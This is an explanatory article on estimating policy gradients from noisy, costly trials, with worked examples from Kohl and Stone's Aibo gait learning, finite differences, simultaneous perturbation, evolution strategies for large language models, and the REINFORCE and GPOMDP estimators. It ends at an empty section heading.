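# Estimating policy gradients when trials are noisy, expensive or dangerous

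## What is a policy gradient, and why must it be estimated from trials?

A policy gradient is a list of slopes that shows how to adjust a decision rule so that it earns more reward on average. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour in response. Some reinforcement learning methods first learn how good each situation is and derive a rule from those values. Policy gradient methods adjust the numbers in the rule directly, as Peters and Bagnell explain in *Policy Gradient Methods*. Peters and Schaal (2008), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills with policy gradients*, trace the use of these methods on robots to the early 1990s. Researchers now also use them to train language models.

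### A walking robot with twelve settings

Sony's Aibo was a small four-legged consumer robot that university teams used to play robot soccer, where walking faster helps a team win. Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, set out to make the Aibo walk faster. In their design, each foot moves along a half-ellipse, and twelve numbers determine the whole gait. These include the length of the half-ellipse, the height of the front and rear of the body, and the fraction of time each foot spends on the ground.

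A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Its *parameters*, written θ, are the numbers that can be adjusted. For the Aibo, θ is the list of twelve gait settings. A *trial*, also called an episode, trajectory or rollout, is one complete run of a policy. In Kohl and Stone's experiment, a trial was one walk between two landmarks, which the robot timed itself. The *return* is the total reward collected in a trial, which here was a single number, the walking speed.

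This policy is about as simple as policies get, since the twelve numbers stay fixed during the walk and the sensors serve only for small steering corrections. Most policies decide afresh many times per trial. Imagine a controller that picks new leg commands 50 times a second during a ten-second walk. Its *horizon*, the number of decisions in one trial, is 500. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow the successive decisions (the distance covered since the last one, say), the return is

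R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 decisions later counts for 37% of its value, and a reward at the end of the walk counts for less than 1%. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally and the return is their sum.

Two trials of the same policy seldom give the same return. A Harvard course chapter, *Policy Gradient Methods*, lists three sources of chance: the situation in which the trial starts, the policy's own choices, and the way the world responds. Many policies pick actions at random, with probabilities that depend on θ, in order to try alternatives. Because of all this randomness, a single fast walk is weak evidence that a policy is good. The quantity to improve is the policy's *value*, J(θ), which is the average return it would have over endlessly many trials and so can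 never be observed directly.

### Gradient ascent

The *policy gradient*, written ∇J(θ), contains one slope for each parameter: how fast J rises as that parameter increases and the others stay put. Taken together the slopes point in the direction of steepest improvement. *Gradient ascent* moves the parameters a little way in that direction, finds the slopes at the new place, and repeats:

θ becomes θ + α∇J(θ)

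The *step size* α sets how far each update goes. Suppose that lengthening the Aibo's stride by 1 cm would increase its speed by 4 mm/s, and raising its body by 1 cm would reduce it by 2 mm/s. With α = 0.1, the update lengthens the stride by 0.4 cm and lowers the body by 0.2 cm, for a predicted gain of 1.6 + 0.4 = 2 mm/s.

That prediction relies on the slopes staying the same along the way, and they don't quite. If L is the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance moved, a standard inequality puts the gain from one update at no less than

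α‖∇J‖² (1 − Lα/2)

where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient, a measure of how steep the hill is. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = 1/L and vanishes at α = 2/L. Longer steps may overshoot and leave the policy worse than before; very short ones are safe but need many updates. On a physical machine overshooting has a further cost. Peters and Schaal want every change of policy to be smooth, because a drastic one can be hazardous for the robot and its surroundings.

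Gradient ascent also stops at a local peak, a setting from which every small change makes things worse, even if there is a higher peak elsewhere, so the result depends on where the search starts. When Kohl and Stone started from a finely hand-tuned gait, their search had to escape a local peak before it reached 260 mm/s. Starting from a gait with only slight tuning led to 186 mm/s. The best start was a rough but reasonable gait, which 23 updates improved to 291 mm/s, faster than the best earlier hand-tuned (254 mm/s) and learned (270 mm/s) gaits.

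The steepest direction also depends on the units of the parameters. *Policy Gradient Estimation*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022), gives a small example. A policy draws a number at random between θ₁ and θ₂ and receives that number as its reward. Its value is (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, so both slopes are ½. If we write the upper limit as 100 times a new parameter, the available policies stay the same, but the slopes become ½ and 50, and gradient ascent will change almost only the second parameter. The Aibo's settings mix centimetres, seconds and fractions, and Kohl and Stone had to choose a separate size of test change for each kind.

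### Why calculus alone does not give the gradient

In the example just given, anyone can write down J and differentiate it. For a robot the formula has a gap. J(θ) is the sum, over every way a trial could go, of the return times the probability of the trial going that way. That probability is itself a product:

(probability of the starting situation) × (probability of each action, given the situation) × (probability of each next situation, given the last one and the action)

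The designer wrote the policy and so knows the middle factor exactly. The last factor depends on how the world behaves. For a walking robot, that includes the grip of the carpet, the slack in the gears and the charge in the battery, and nobody has an equation for all of that. When the workings of the world and the reward are both known, back-propagation (the standard procedure for computing derivatives through a chain of calculations) is a convenient way to compute the gradient, as University of Washington lecture notes, also titled *Policy Gradient Methods*, point out. In reinforcement learning, one or both are often unknown.

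An engineer can try to supply the missing information with a model, and control engineers were doing so by 1970. Peters and Schaal object that a robot meant to learn on its own can't rely on someone having modelled every detail of its body and surroundings. Kohl and Stone had no accurate simulator for the Aibo. They also cite evidence that its feet follow a path markedly different from the programmed half-ellipse, so even a perfect description of the commands would not have described how the robot walked.

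J also may not have a slope everywhere. *Black-Box Policy Optimization*, another set of Washington notes, warns that a tiny change in θ can make J jump. For example, a foot that clears the edge of a rug at one setting may catch on it at a slightly lower one.

The remaining option is to run trials and observe the returns. We can estimate the slopes either by comparing the returns of slightly altered policies or by recording which of a single policy's random choices went with high returns. Either way, the quality of the estimate depends on how much the returns vary and how many there are.

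### Noise and the square-root law

The usual measure of scatter is the *variance*, the average squared distance between a single return and J(θ). Its square root, the *standard deviation* σ, is in the same units as the return, so it is easier to picture. If timed walks with one fixed gait have σ = 10 mm/s, the speed measured in a single walk typically differs from the gait's true average speed by about 10 mm/s, and sometimes by twice that.

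Averaging helps, because lucky and unlucky walks partly cancel. How much it helps follows in two lines. The variances of independent trials add up, so the sum of N returns has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N, and the square root of that is the *standard error* of the average:

standard error = σ/√N

The standard error is the typical distance between the average of N trials and the true J(θ). When N is reasonably large, the average falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. *Policy Search*, an earlier chapter of the Kochenderfer textbook, uses a simulated cart that balances a pole to show how this distance shrinks as N grows. Repeated evaluations of the same policy vary widely when each uses a few trials, and much less when each uses a hundred.

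The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. In Kohl and Stone's laboratory, with three Aibos walking at once, a trial took about ten seconds on average. At that pace, and with the assumed σ of 10 mm/s, measuring the speed of one gait with an error of 1 mm/s would take 100 walks, or about 17 minutes. Reducing the error to 0.1 mm/s would take 10,000 walks and more than a day.

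The same law applies to the gradient. A *batch* is the set of trials run with one policy before its parameters change, including trials of altered copies of that policy if the method compares them. The *batch size* N is the number of trials in the batch. Kohl and Stone tried 15 variants of the current gait before each update and ran each variant three times because single runs were so noisy. Each update therefore took 45 walks and about seven and a half minutes, and the whole experiment took just over 1,000 walks. Averaging three runs reduces the error of a single run by only 42%. The speed of the learned gait still dropped occasionally, and they suggested two possible causes, noise that sent the search the wrong way and a step size that was too large.

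Those two explanations are connected. Let V be the variance of a gradient estimate from a single trial, added up over all parameters, so that a batch of N trials brings it down to V/N. Put the noisy estimate in place of the exact gradient in the earlier inequality, and the average gain from an update is at least

α‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2)(‖∇J‖² + V/N)

provided the estimate is right on average. The first term is the progress that comes from moving uphill. The second is the penalty for overshooting, and noise adds to it, since random movement in useless directions is still movement. If V/N is nine times ‖∇J‖², the longest step that still guarantees an average gain is a tenth of what it would be with an exact gradient. A noisy estimate is therefore usable, but only with short steps, and short steps mean more updates and more trials. A budget of 1,000 trials buys 100 updates with batches of ten or ten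 updates with batches of a hundred, and which is better depends on the noise.

Near a peak, the slopes flatten but the noise usually remains, so a step size that worked well early in learning later moves the parameters around the peak without bringing them closer. The Harvard chapter describes this as fast early progress followed by a plateau whose height depends on the variance. Smaller steps or larger batches raise the plateau. The theorems behind this assume that J is a single smooth hill, which it rarely is, so they're more useful as a guide than as a guarantee.

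### Bias

Running more trials reduces random error but not bias. An estimate is *unbiased* if it would be right on average over endlessly many repetitions, even if individual estimates vary widely, and *biased* if that average would be wrong. For example, if an Aibo's clock always started a fifth of a second late, every walk would be measured as faster than it was, and averaging ten thousand walks would reduce the noise without correcting that error.

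Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray argue that a biased method can still be attractive if its variance is low, because its estimate settles down after fewer trials. The average squared error of an estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance, and the square root of that sum gives the typical error. Suppose an unbiased method has a single-trial standard deviation of 10, while a biased one is off by 2 but has a standard deviation of only 3. After four trials, the typical error is 5 for the unbiased method and 2.5 for the biased one. After a hundred trials, it is 1 for the unbiased method and just over 2 for the biased one. The biased method is better up to 22 trials, and the unbiased one is better from the 23rd on. Someone who can run only a dozen trials therefore has good reason to accept some bias, though in practice it is hard to find out how large the bias is without running the trials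 one hoped to save.

### The problem and where it arises

Three facts together make a policy gradient hard to estimate. First, returns vary from trial to trial even when θ stays the same, and Kochenderfer and his co-authors call this variance a major challenge of the whole approach. Second, policies close enough together to reveal a slope differ little in value, often by less than the random variation in a single trial's return. Third, trials use up resources, so running more of them to reduce the error, which shrinks only by the square-root law, soon becomes impractical. Even the cheap Aibo experiment needed fresh batteries about once an hour, and when Kohl and Stone started from random settings, the robots moved violently and often broke down.

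Robots are the classic case. Most policy search algorithms need thousands of trials, which *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) considers often infeasible on a physical machine. With vehicles, a bad trial can end in a crash. In *Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues first fitted a model of their helicopter's noisy dynamics, then had the program learn to hover in the model. In medicine, the policy is a rule for choosing treatments, a trial is one patient's course of care, and a poor choice harms the patient. For an agent built on a language model, θ can contain billions of numbers, and a trial is one complete attempt at a task such as repairing a program. Such a trial uses mainly computing time, as long as the agent works in a sealed-off test environment.

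## Why does trying two similar policies say so little about which is better?

The more similar two policies are, the smaller the difference in value we have to detect, but the results of each trial remain just as noisy.

Suppose we run each policy n times and subtract one average return from the other. Each average has variance σ²/n. Variances of independent quantities add up even under subtraction, because good luck for one policy and bad luck for the other push the difference the same way. The variance of the difference is therefore 2σ²/n, and its square root is

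standard error of a difference = σ√(2/n)

Let Δ be the true gap in value. When n is reasonably large, the measured difference follows a bell curve centred on Δ, and the comparison gives the right order whenever the measured difference has the right sign. A bell curve has 95% of its weight above the point that lies 1.645 standard errors below its centre. For 95% confidence, then, Δ must equal 1.645σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

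n = 2(1.645σ/Δ)²

If two policies have expected returns of 500 and 501, and single trials have a standard deviation of 50, then after ten trials of each the standard error of the difference is 22, more than twenty times the gap. The better policy has the higher average about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rises to 56% with a hundred trials of each and 67% with a thousand. Reaching 95% takes about 13,500 trials of each, or 27,000 in all. If the gap were half a point, it would take 54,000 of each, because halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed.

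For nearby policies, Δ is roughly the slope of J times the distance between them, so halving that distance quadruples the number of trials needed. The formula assumes that the two sets of trials are independent. Running both policies against the same random events can greatly reduce the number needed. The bell curve is also a poor approximation if rare disasters dominate the average.

Picking the worse of two similar policies does little harm in a one-off choice. Farahmand's *Policy Search Methods* gives a bound for trying m policies n times each and keeping the one with the highest average return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy falls short of the best of them by no more than a constant times √(ln(2m/δ)/n). Because this bound depends on m only through its logarithm, choosing among 1,000 policies at δ = 5% takes about 2.4 times as many trials per policy as choosing between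 two, though all 1,000 must be tried. Estimating a gradient requires more accuracy, because it means dividing the small difference in return by the small distance between the policies, which magnifies the error too.

### Finite differences

The most direct way to estimate a slope is to raise one parameter by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare:

slope ≈ (average return at θ + h − average return at θ − h) / 2h

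This is a *central finite difference*. With n trials on each side, the numerator has variance 2σ²/n. Dividing by 2h divides that variance by 4h², so the estimate has variance σ²/(2nh²). Making h ten times smaller makes the variance a hundred times larger.

A large h causes a different problem, a bias that more trials do not reduce. Because J is not a straight line, the slope between two distant points can differ from the slope midway between them. If J bends by the same amount on both sides of the midpoint, the effects cancel, so the bias comes from the change in the bend. For small h, it is close to Bh², where B is one sixth of the third derivative of J.

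Return to the imaginary stride setting whose true slope is 4 mm/s per centimetre, with σ = 10 mm/s, and let B be 1. With 25 walks on each side, the errors are:

| h (cm) | Bias | Random error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

At h = 0.1 the noise is more than three times the slope, so the estimate often has the wrong sign. At h = 2 there is almost no noise, but the bias is as large as the slope.

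The best compromise minimises the squared bias plus the variance, B²h⁴ + σ²/(2nh²). Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h = (σ²/(4nB²))^(1/6)

and, at that h, an average squared error of 3(Bσ²/(4n))^(2/3). The typical error is the square root of this, so it falls as n to the power −1/3. That is slower than the square-root law for an ordinary average. Halving the error takes eight times as many trials instead of four, and cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many instead of a hundred. The extra cost arises because every reduction in bias requires a smaller h, which lets some of the noise back in. In the stride example, 200 walks on each side allow h to shrink to 0.7 cm and bring the typical error down from 1.7 to 0.9.

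Altering only one of the two policies to save trials (a *forward difference*) makes the bias grow in proportion to h instead of h², because the effects of curvature on the two sides no longer cancel. Lam, Li and Zhang (2020) note in *Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations* that the best attainable average squared error then falls only as n to the power −1/2. The typical error falls as n to the power −1/4, so halving it takes sixteen times as many trials.

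Rearranging the test points can do little to improve on the central difference. Lam and colleagues compared estimators by their worst-case error over all functions whose curvature changes no faster than a given limit. For a single parameter, they proved that the central difference is exactly the best among all weighted sums of observed returns, and that no estimator of any kind improves on it by more than a constant factor. The slow rate is therefore unavoidable when noisy trials are the only source of information about J. An estimator that uses additional knowledge, such as the formula for the policy's own choices, can converge faster.

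The best h depends on σ and B, which are unknown in practice. *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration* (Li, Lam and Peng, 2026) uses a small part of the budget to estimate them from pilot trials at two values of h. Half the difference in return should be close to (slope × h) + Bh³, so the two values of h give two equations, which can be solved for B. It estimates σ from the scatter of the pilot results, then runs the remaining trials at the h calculated from both estimates. Rough estimates are enough because the error hardly changes when h is close to its best value. As the budget grows, the share needed for the pilot shrinks towards zero.

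Errors remained large in their test on a simulated queue, which estimated how the total time that the first ten customers spend in the system changes with the arrival rate. The true slope was 0.946. With a budget of 1,000 pairs of runs, the average squared error was 0.13, against 0.36 or more for three fixed rules for choosing h. An average squared error of 0.13 means a typical error of 0.36, over a third of the slope, even after 2,000 runs and with a well-chosen h. On very small budgets, the pilot can make the estimate worse. In some other tests with 40 pairs, one of the fixed rules did better, though nobody could have known in advance which one.

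### Changing every parameter at once

A policy with p parameters has p slopes. The obvious way to estimate them is one at a time, which takes two altered policies per slope, or 2pn trials in total if each altered policy is tried n times. Each trial then helps estimate only one slope.

*Simultaneous perturbation*, which the engineer James Spall introduced in the 1990s, uses every trial to estimate every slope. A coin toss for each parameter decides whether it goes up or down by h. The policy runs once with these changes and once with all of them reversed. The first run's return minus the second's, divided by 2h, is the estimate for every slope, with its sign flipped for the parameters that went down in the first run.

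An example with two parameters and no noise shows why this works. Suppose the true slopes are 4 and −2. If both parameters go up together, the measured change per unit step is 4 − 2 = 2, and the estimates are 2 and 2. If the first goes up and the second down, the change is 4 + 2 = 6, and the estimates are 6 and −6. Both pairs of estimates are wrong, but they average to the true slopes, 4 and −2, because the other parameter's effect enters each estimate with a random sign and averages out.

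Spall's method changes all p parameters in every trial, so with n pairs of trials, noisy returns contribute σ²/(2nh²) to the variance of each slope. Testing one parameter at a time, with the same h and the same total number of pairs, leaves only n/p pairs per slope and makes that contribution p times as large. This is why *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) states that, under reasonable assumptions, Spall's method can perform about as well as finite differences with p times fewer samples.

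One drawback offsetting this saving is that the influence of the other parameters averages out only gradually. Until it does, it acts as additional noise, adding the sum of the other squared slopes, divided by n, to the variance of each estimate. Lam and colleagues show that for this reason the worst-case error of random perturbation has no upper limit unless one knows a limit on the gradient. If returns had no noise, testing parameters one at a time would be better, since 2p trials would give every slope without interference. Random perturbation is attractive when noise in the returns is a larger problem than this interference.

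The second drawback is a different bias. Changing all parameters together moves the policy further than changing one, and it brings in the parameters' effects on each other's slopes. Li and colleagues worked out the best attainable error of both methods and found that neither is always better. For twelve parameters with equal third derivatives and no such interactions, simultaneous perturbation needs a twelfth as many trials as changing one parameter at a time. If the interaction terms are as large as the others and all have the same sign, it needs nearly three times as many.

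The Washington notes *Black-Box Policy Optimization* describe a related method that uses least squares to fit a plane to the returns of many randomly altered policies. The fit separates each parameter's effect from the others, provided there are at least as many altered policies as parameters.

### The Aibo experiment

Kohl and Stone's work on the Aibo is an early example of changing many settings at once on real robots. To make each altered gait, the program randomly raised, lowered or left alone each of the current gait's twelve settings. The changes were small, such as 0.35 cm in foot position and 0.016 seconds in the time a foot takes to complete its path.

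To find the slope for one setting, the program sorted the batch's 15 gaits, each walked three times, by whether that setting had been lowered, left unchanged or raised, and averaged the speeds in each group. In Kohl and Stone's example, the averages are 210 mm/s for the lowered group, 220 for the unchanged and 240 for the raised. The adjustment is the raised average minus the lowered one, or +30. If the unchanged group was the fastest, the setting stayed as it was. The program repeated this for each of the twelve settings, using the same 15 gaits. It then scaled the list of adjustments to a fixed length and added it to the current gait.

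Sharing trials among the settings made the comparisons more precise. Each group held about five gaits, or 15 walks. If single walks scatter by 10 mm/s, as assumed earlier, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 10√(2/15), or 3.7 mm/s, plus some interference from the other eleven settings. Testing the settings one at a time would have spread the same 45 walks over 24 gaits, fewer than two walks each, and the standard error would have been about 10 mm/s.

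The robots reached their best speed, 291 mm/s, after about three hours, and further training brought no improvement. The learned gait aimed to keep each foot on the ground only 43% of the time. This surprised its designers, who had assumed that a good trot always keeps two feet down.

The choice of h probably contributed to both suspected causes of the setbacks, noise and long steps. Kohl and Stone kept the changes small because even a slight adjustment could alter the speed a great deal, but noise most easily hides the effects of small changes. They took long steps to compensate for the small changes. Every step had the same length, so a batch that was mostly noise moved the gait as far as an informative one.

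The method also needed a starting gait that already worked. An unstable one can break the robots, as the random settings did, so Kohl and Stone concluded that the method was probably not yet suitable for finding a first stable walk, such as one for a two-legged robot.

*Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2004), a companion paper, compared this procedure with three others on the same robots. Hill climbing, which moves to the fastest of the altered gaits, also beat the team's best hand-tuned walk. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the settings of successful gaits, did worse, as did the simplex method, which keeps thirteen gaits and repeatedly tries to replace the slowest. Every move the simplex method makes depends on which of two measured speeds is higher, so one would expect noise to harm it. In a simulated test with adjustable noise, it performed well when there was little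 noise and got sharply worse as the noise grew.

The ranking is less certain, because each result averaged only two training runs. The simplex method caught up with hill climbing once Kohl and Stone made it restart more often around its best gait. A team at the University of Newcastle in Australia reported a learned walk of 296 mm/s at about the same time, using a genetic algorithm and its own gait design.

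### Evolution strategies

Twelve parameters are very few by current standards. *Evolution strategies* apply the same idea to neural networks with millions or billions of parameters. The program makes N copies of the current policy and adds a different random perturbation to each. Every parameter of every copy shifts by h times a random number drawn from a bell curve. Each copy then receives a score, the average return of its trials. The program subtracts the mean score from all scores, divides by their standard deviation, and moves the original policy by

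(α/N) × the sum of (normalised score × perturbation)

Each update moves the policy towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below. The name comes from biology, with the copies as offspring and N as the population size.

On average, this update follows the gradient of a smoothed version of J, in which the value at each point is an average over the perturbed policies around it. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) equates the bias of such methods with the difference between the smoothed gradient and the true one. Smoothing can also help, because it turns a sudden jump in J, such as one caused by a foot catching on a rug, into a slope that the method can follow.

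The noise grows with the number of parameters, d. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, derive by how much. Split each perturbation into its movement along the gradient, which is a single random number u, and its movement in the other d − 1 directions, which has a length of about √(d−1). If J is straight nearby and the scores contain no noise, a copy's normalised score is simply u. The update's movement along the gradient is then α times the average of u², which is α. In the other directions the N perturbations partly cancel, and what remains is

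α√((d−1)/N)

With a population of 30, the useless movement is about 0.6 times the useful movement for a policy with twelve parameters, and about 15,000 times for one with 7 billion. In the larger policy, the update is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and making the two movements equal in size would take about 7 billion copies per update.

Numbers like these seemed to rule out evolution strategies for language models. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with no more than a few million parameters. Then Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained all the parameters of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. The models learned Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The researchers compared evolution strategies with PPO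 and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that vary the model's choice of words instead of its parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 31% to 67%, while the other two methods reached 53% to 55%. Averaged over seven models, the gain was 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. All methods had the same number of attempts at problems, and the researchers also tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model. However, they made this comparison on only one kind of puzzle.

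How can an update that is almost all noise improve a model? Dailey and colleagues explain it by the curvature of J. Random movement does harm only in directions in which J bends downwards. To a good approximation, the average gain from one update is

αs‖∇J‖ − (α²/2N) × (total curvature)

Here s is the correlation between a copy's score and its position along the gradient, and the total curvature is the sum of the downward bends over all d directions. The inequality in the previous section was more pessimistic because it used the sharpest curvature for every direction. If J is nearly flat in most of the 7 billion directions, the total is small, and 30 copies may be enough to make the second term negligible, in which case larger populations add little. The team found that the gain per update on a Sudoku task levelled off at a population of about 30.

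Their experiments also produced the paradox in the paper's title: partway through training, all 30 copies regularly scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. In so many dimensions, random perturbations all have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences still show which direction improves the model. Moving towards the single best copy also improved the model, but more slowly than using the weighted average.

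The dilemma over h reappears here. With perturbations a quarter or a tenth of the usual size, some copies did beat the original model, but training made much less progress. The models in these tests always gave their most likely answer, so their scores involved no randomness, but tiny changes in the parameters still flip individual answers between right and wrong. This jitter at small h and curvature at very large h both obscure the slope and reduce s.

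In Dailey and colleagues' main experiments, each of the 30 copies in the population attempted 800 problems, so one update used 24,000 attempts and a run of 500 updates used 12 million. Averaging over 800 problems makes each copy's score reliable, and giving all copies the same problems ensures that none scores higher because it drew easier ones. This many attempts is practical for short puzzles on a computer, but three Aibos walking at the same time, at ten seconds per walk, would need about 22 hours for a single update of that size.

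Other work reduces the computation each perturbation needs. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains almost 17 million numbers, so drawing a fresh random number for each of them, for every copy, is slow. EGGROLL, introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), builds the perturbation by multiplying two thin matrices, which in the extreme case takes only 8,192 random numbers. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that restricting perturbations this way adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at this width, as long as J is close to linear nearby. They also replaced EGGROLL's two opposite evaluations per perturbation with one. With equal computing time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none.

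Researchers disagree about whether the random movement is harmless. It accumulates with each update, like a random walk. With the settings of Dailey and colleagues, the average parameter drifts by about 0.002 over 500 updates, twice the size of a test perturbation. The training score shows whether this drift hurts performance on the training task, but not whether it hurts the model's other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that other abilities do suffer. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this finding comes from a small training set, one training task and one test of other abilities, so the model may have overfitted its few training examples.

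## How can the trials of a single policy yield a gradient, and how noisy is it?

The formula for the policy's action probabilities, combined with a record of which random choices went with high returns, gives a gradient estimate that is right on average. This method needs no altered copies of the policy, unlike finite differences and evolution strategies, which don't use the formula.

### The REINFORCE estimate

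Let τ stand for one particular way a trial could go, p(τ) for its probability and R(τ) for its return. In these symbols, the value of the policy is

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

Changing θ changes how likely each course of events is, but not the return that it brings. The gradient is therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇p(τ) R(τ)

Trials cannot estimate this sum directly, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain. Running the policy produces each τ with frequency p(τ), so an average over trials can only estimate a sum in which p(τ) appears as a weight. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log p = ∇p/p, supplies the missing weight. It means that ∇p = p ∇log p, and so

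∇J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

This is the average of R(τ) ∇log p(τ) over endlessly many trials.

The unknown behaviour of the world is still a factor in p(τ), but the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log p(τ) = log(probability of the start) + Σ log(probability of each action) + Σ log(probability of each next situation)

Only the middle sum contains θ. Changing the policy's parameters does not change the grip of the carpet, so the first and last parts have zero slope, whatever their values are. What remains is the gradient of the log-probability of each chosen action, known as its *score*. For a trial with T decisions, the estimate is

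R(τ) × (score₁ + score₂ + … + score_T)

A score gives the direction to move θ to make the chosen action more likely, and the return sets how strongly to move that way. The REINFORCE estimate, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, multiplies the two and averages the result over a batch of trials. Peters and Schaal cite forerunners of this method from as early as 1968.

REINFORCE doesn't require choosing a test distance h, and even a single trial gives an unbiased estimate. It also works when the return jumps, for example because a foot suddenly catches on a rug, since it differentiates only the policy's probabilities. Its error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of trials, which is faster than the best central difference. Peters and Schaal note that no method can have a faster rate, however random the system. The policy must choose actions at random, with probabilities that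 change smoothly with θ.

### A choice between two actions

The error can be large even when the rate is good. Suppose a trial is a single choice between two actions, where the first always earns 100 and the second always earns 101. The policy has one parameter, θ, and picks the second action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is ½ at θ = 0. Differentiating the logarithms of p and 1 − p gives a score of 1 − p = +0.5 for the second action and −p = −0.5 for the first. The value of the policy is 100 + p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25 at θ = 0.

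Each trial gives an estimate of either 100 × (−0.5) = −50 or 101 × 0.5 = +50.5. These average to the true gradient, 0.25, but each lies 50.25 away from it. The standard error after N trials is therefore 50.25/√N. For the gradient to be twice its standard error, √N must be 402, which means about 160,000 trials.

A person could identify the better action by trying each once and comparing the rewards. The gradient estimate is so poor because both returns are large and positive, so every trial pushes the policy strongly towards the action just taken. The average then depends mostly on how often each action was sampled. If a batch of 100 trials contains 53 first actions and 47 second ones, the estimate is −2.8, which has the wrong sign and is eleven times the size of the true gradient. A batch of 100 gets the sign right only 54% of the time. The standard remedy is to subtract a reference level,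 called a baseline, from the return.

### Crediting rewards only to earlier actions

In longer trials, REINFORCE also multiplies each score by rewards that arrived before the policy chose the action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the problem by multiplying out the estimate. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the scores of three decisions, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the rewards that follow them. Of the nine products in (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)(r₁ + r₂ + r₃), three (f₂r₁, f₃r₁ and f₃r₂) pair a score with an earlier reward.

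These three average to zero because earlier rewards are already fixed at the moment of a choice, and the average score over the possible actions is zero. That average is the sum of (probability × ∇log probability), which equals the sum of the gradients of the probabilities. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero. In the two-action example, the scores −0.5 and +0.5 cancel.

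Products that average to zero contribute only noise, so the estimator known as GPOMDP leaves them out:

r₁f₁ + r₂(f₁ + f₂) + r₃(f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

With discounting, each reward is also multiplied by its power of γ. In a trial of 500 decisions, dropping the products that pair a score with an earlier reward removes 124,750 of the 250,000 products. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) reaches the same result without dropping any terms. J is the sum of the average rewards at each decision, and each average depends only on the trial up to that point, so applying the log-derivative identity to each shortened trial introduces no scores from later decisions.

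Grouping the same products by action multiplies each score by the sum of the rewards that follow it, called the *reward-to-go*. Peters and Schaal point out that the two forms are the same estimate, although their different origins at first puzzled researchers. Many writers, including Shen and colleagues, restart the discount at every action when they write the reward-to-go. If γ is below 1, this gives later actions more weight than they have in J, so the estimate no longer averages to exactly ∇J.

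The original GPOMDP algorithm was for a process that never ends. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, describe it as a running tally. At each decision, the program multiplies the old tally by a number β between 0 and 1, adds the newest score, and multiplies the result by the next reward. A small β makes old actions fade quickly. This reduces the variance, which grows as 1/(1 − β)², but biases the estimate against actions whose rewards come late. Peters and Schaal call this fading highly dangerous in robotics, because even in simple control problems a small β can lead to the worst possible policy.

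To see how much GPOMDP saves, let the policy make the two-action choice ten times per trial and collect 100 or 101 each time. The true gradient is now 2.5. The table gives the number of trials after which it is twice its standard error:

| Estimate | Rewards credited to each action | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | All ten | 1.6 million |
| GPOMDP | Its own and all later ones | 620,000 |
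| Estimate with inside knowledge | Its own only | 16,000 |

The estimate in the last row requires knowing that actions in this game don't affect later rewards. Usually nobody knows that. A step early in a walk may cause a stumble two seconds later, so every later reward has to count toward that step. Even with GPOMDP, not knowing which action earned a reward makes the estimate worse by a factor of nearly 40 here.

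Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, write that GPOMDP "typically" has less variance than REINFORCE, but there are exceptions. Suppose a coin toss sets the first of two rewards to +10 or −10, and the second reward always cancels it. The return is always zero, so REINFORCE correctly estimates a gradient of zero. GPOMDP's estimate is noisy because it multiplies the second score by the second reward alone. If the only reward comes at the end, GPOMDP and undiscounted REINFORCE are identical, because no score comes after the reward. Language models are often trained this way, with one grade for a whole answer.

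### The world and the starting situation

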